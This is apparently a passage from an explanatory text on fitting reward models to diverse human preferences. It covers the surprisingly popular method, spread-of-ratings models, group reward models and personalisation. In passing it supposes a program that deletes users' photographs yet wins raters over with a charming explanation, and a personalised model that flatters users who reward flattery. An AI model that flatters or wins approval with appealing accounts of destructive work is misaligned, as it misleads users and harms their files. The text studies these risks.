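In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another way to find the right answer when most people get it wrong. Each person says which answer they think is right and predicts how many other people will choose each one. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that it isn't also expect others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted.

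This method could correct the result in the case where 20 raters ran both programs and saw A delete photographs, but A still won by 62 to 38. Suppose the other 80 raters expect A to get 70 per cent of the votes on average, and the 20 expect it to get 85 per cent because they can see how charming its explanation is. The average prediction is then 73 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B. B got 38 per cent, more than predicted, so the method correctly selects B.

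The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than predicted, works only if the people who know the truth also understand what misleads everyone else. It can't help when nobody has noticed a fault. Nor can it help in matters of pure taste, where there is no correct answer to find. If people predict that 20 per cent will like salted liquorice and 30 per cent do, liking it is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that people underestimated how many others like it.

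### Predicting a spread of ratings

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this so that developers could see where raters are likely to disagree. They tested it on two sets of ratings from Anthropic. In one set, raters were told to look for the more helpful response, and in the other, for the one that refused harmful requests. The researchers trained the model on both sets together without marking which set each rating came from, and it still gave wide ranges to responses on which the two aims conflicted.

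The researchers then scored responses by giving more weight to the low end of each range. This made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This method makes sense for dangerous requests, but it would suit poetry less well, because it marks down any poem that some readers love and others hate.

It is difficult to learn the size of the spread from pairwise choices. In the version that Fang and colleagues study, each output has an average score, r, and a standard deviation, s, and

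P(x chosen over y) = Φ((r(x) - r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes can't show how large the spread is. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to individual outputs, which record whether the output clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose that 90 per cent of ratings would put an answer above a low bar set at 0, and 30 per cent would put it above a high bar set at 1. Its average must then be 0.71 and its standard deviation 0.55.

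Fang and colleagues found that this method improved reward models, and the outputs chosen with them, on four datasets in which raters often disagree. But they took the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges instead of the original raters, so the spread of labels partly reflects those judges' standards. A wide spread also doesn't show whether raters have different values, read the question differently or clicked carelessly.

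### Separate reward models for groups and individuals

Developers don't have to choose between A and B if they can give different people different answers. In the worked example, giving A to the 62 people who prefer it and B to the other 38 produces a total gain of 252 points, compared with 190 if everyone gets B and 62 if everyone gets A. But the developer has to know which answer each person prefers. If a share m of each group gets the wrong answer, the total is 252 × (1 - m), which is better than giving everyone B only if m is below about 25 per cent. A simpler option is to show people both answers and let them choose.

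To serve groups separately, developers sort raters by demographic traits or patterns in their choices, then fit a reward model to each group. This assumes the members of a group share a standard, which fits contextualism and relativism better than objectivism. Ratings collected by Ali and colleagues suggest that demographic groups are a poor guide to shared standards. Agreement about toxicity was low within each group, with alpha ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference.

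People also belong to several groups. Ten overlapping groups could form 1,024 combinations, and most of them would have too few raters to learn from. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes an algorithm that trains one model for all the groups. With enough data, it achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee for every group at once. Adding more groups requires little extra data, but small groups require much more. To get equally good results for a group that makes up 1 per cent of raters, a developer needs about ten times as many ratings in total as for one that makes up 10 per cent.

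Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one choice per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because few people would deny that the best coffee for someone is the one they like. A second test used six answers to one question, but a language model had generated the ratings. Neither test shows how well the method would work with people's ratings of AI outputs.

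A separate reward model for each person would need even more data than one for each group. Developers can reduce the data needed by assuming that each person's taste is a mixture of a few common tastes and estimating that mixture from a handful of the person's ratings. In the PRISM conversations, though, knowing more about a person barely improved predictions of their choices.

If personalisation worked better, it could create other problems. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. It could also entrench individual mistakes. A user who rewards flattery would get more of it, and one who judges programs by their explanations would get programs with appealing explanations, even if the programs deleted her files. A developer could personalise tone and length while holding facts and code to one standard for everyone, but would need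 separate ratings for each.
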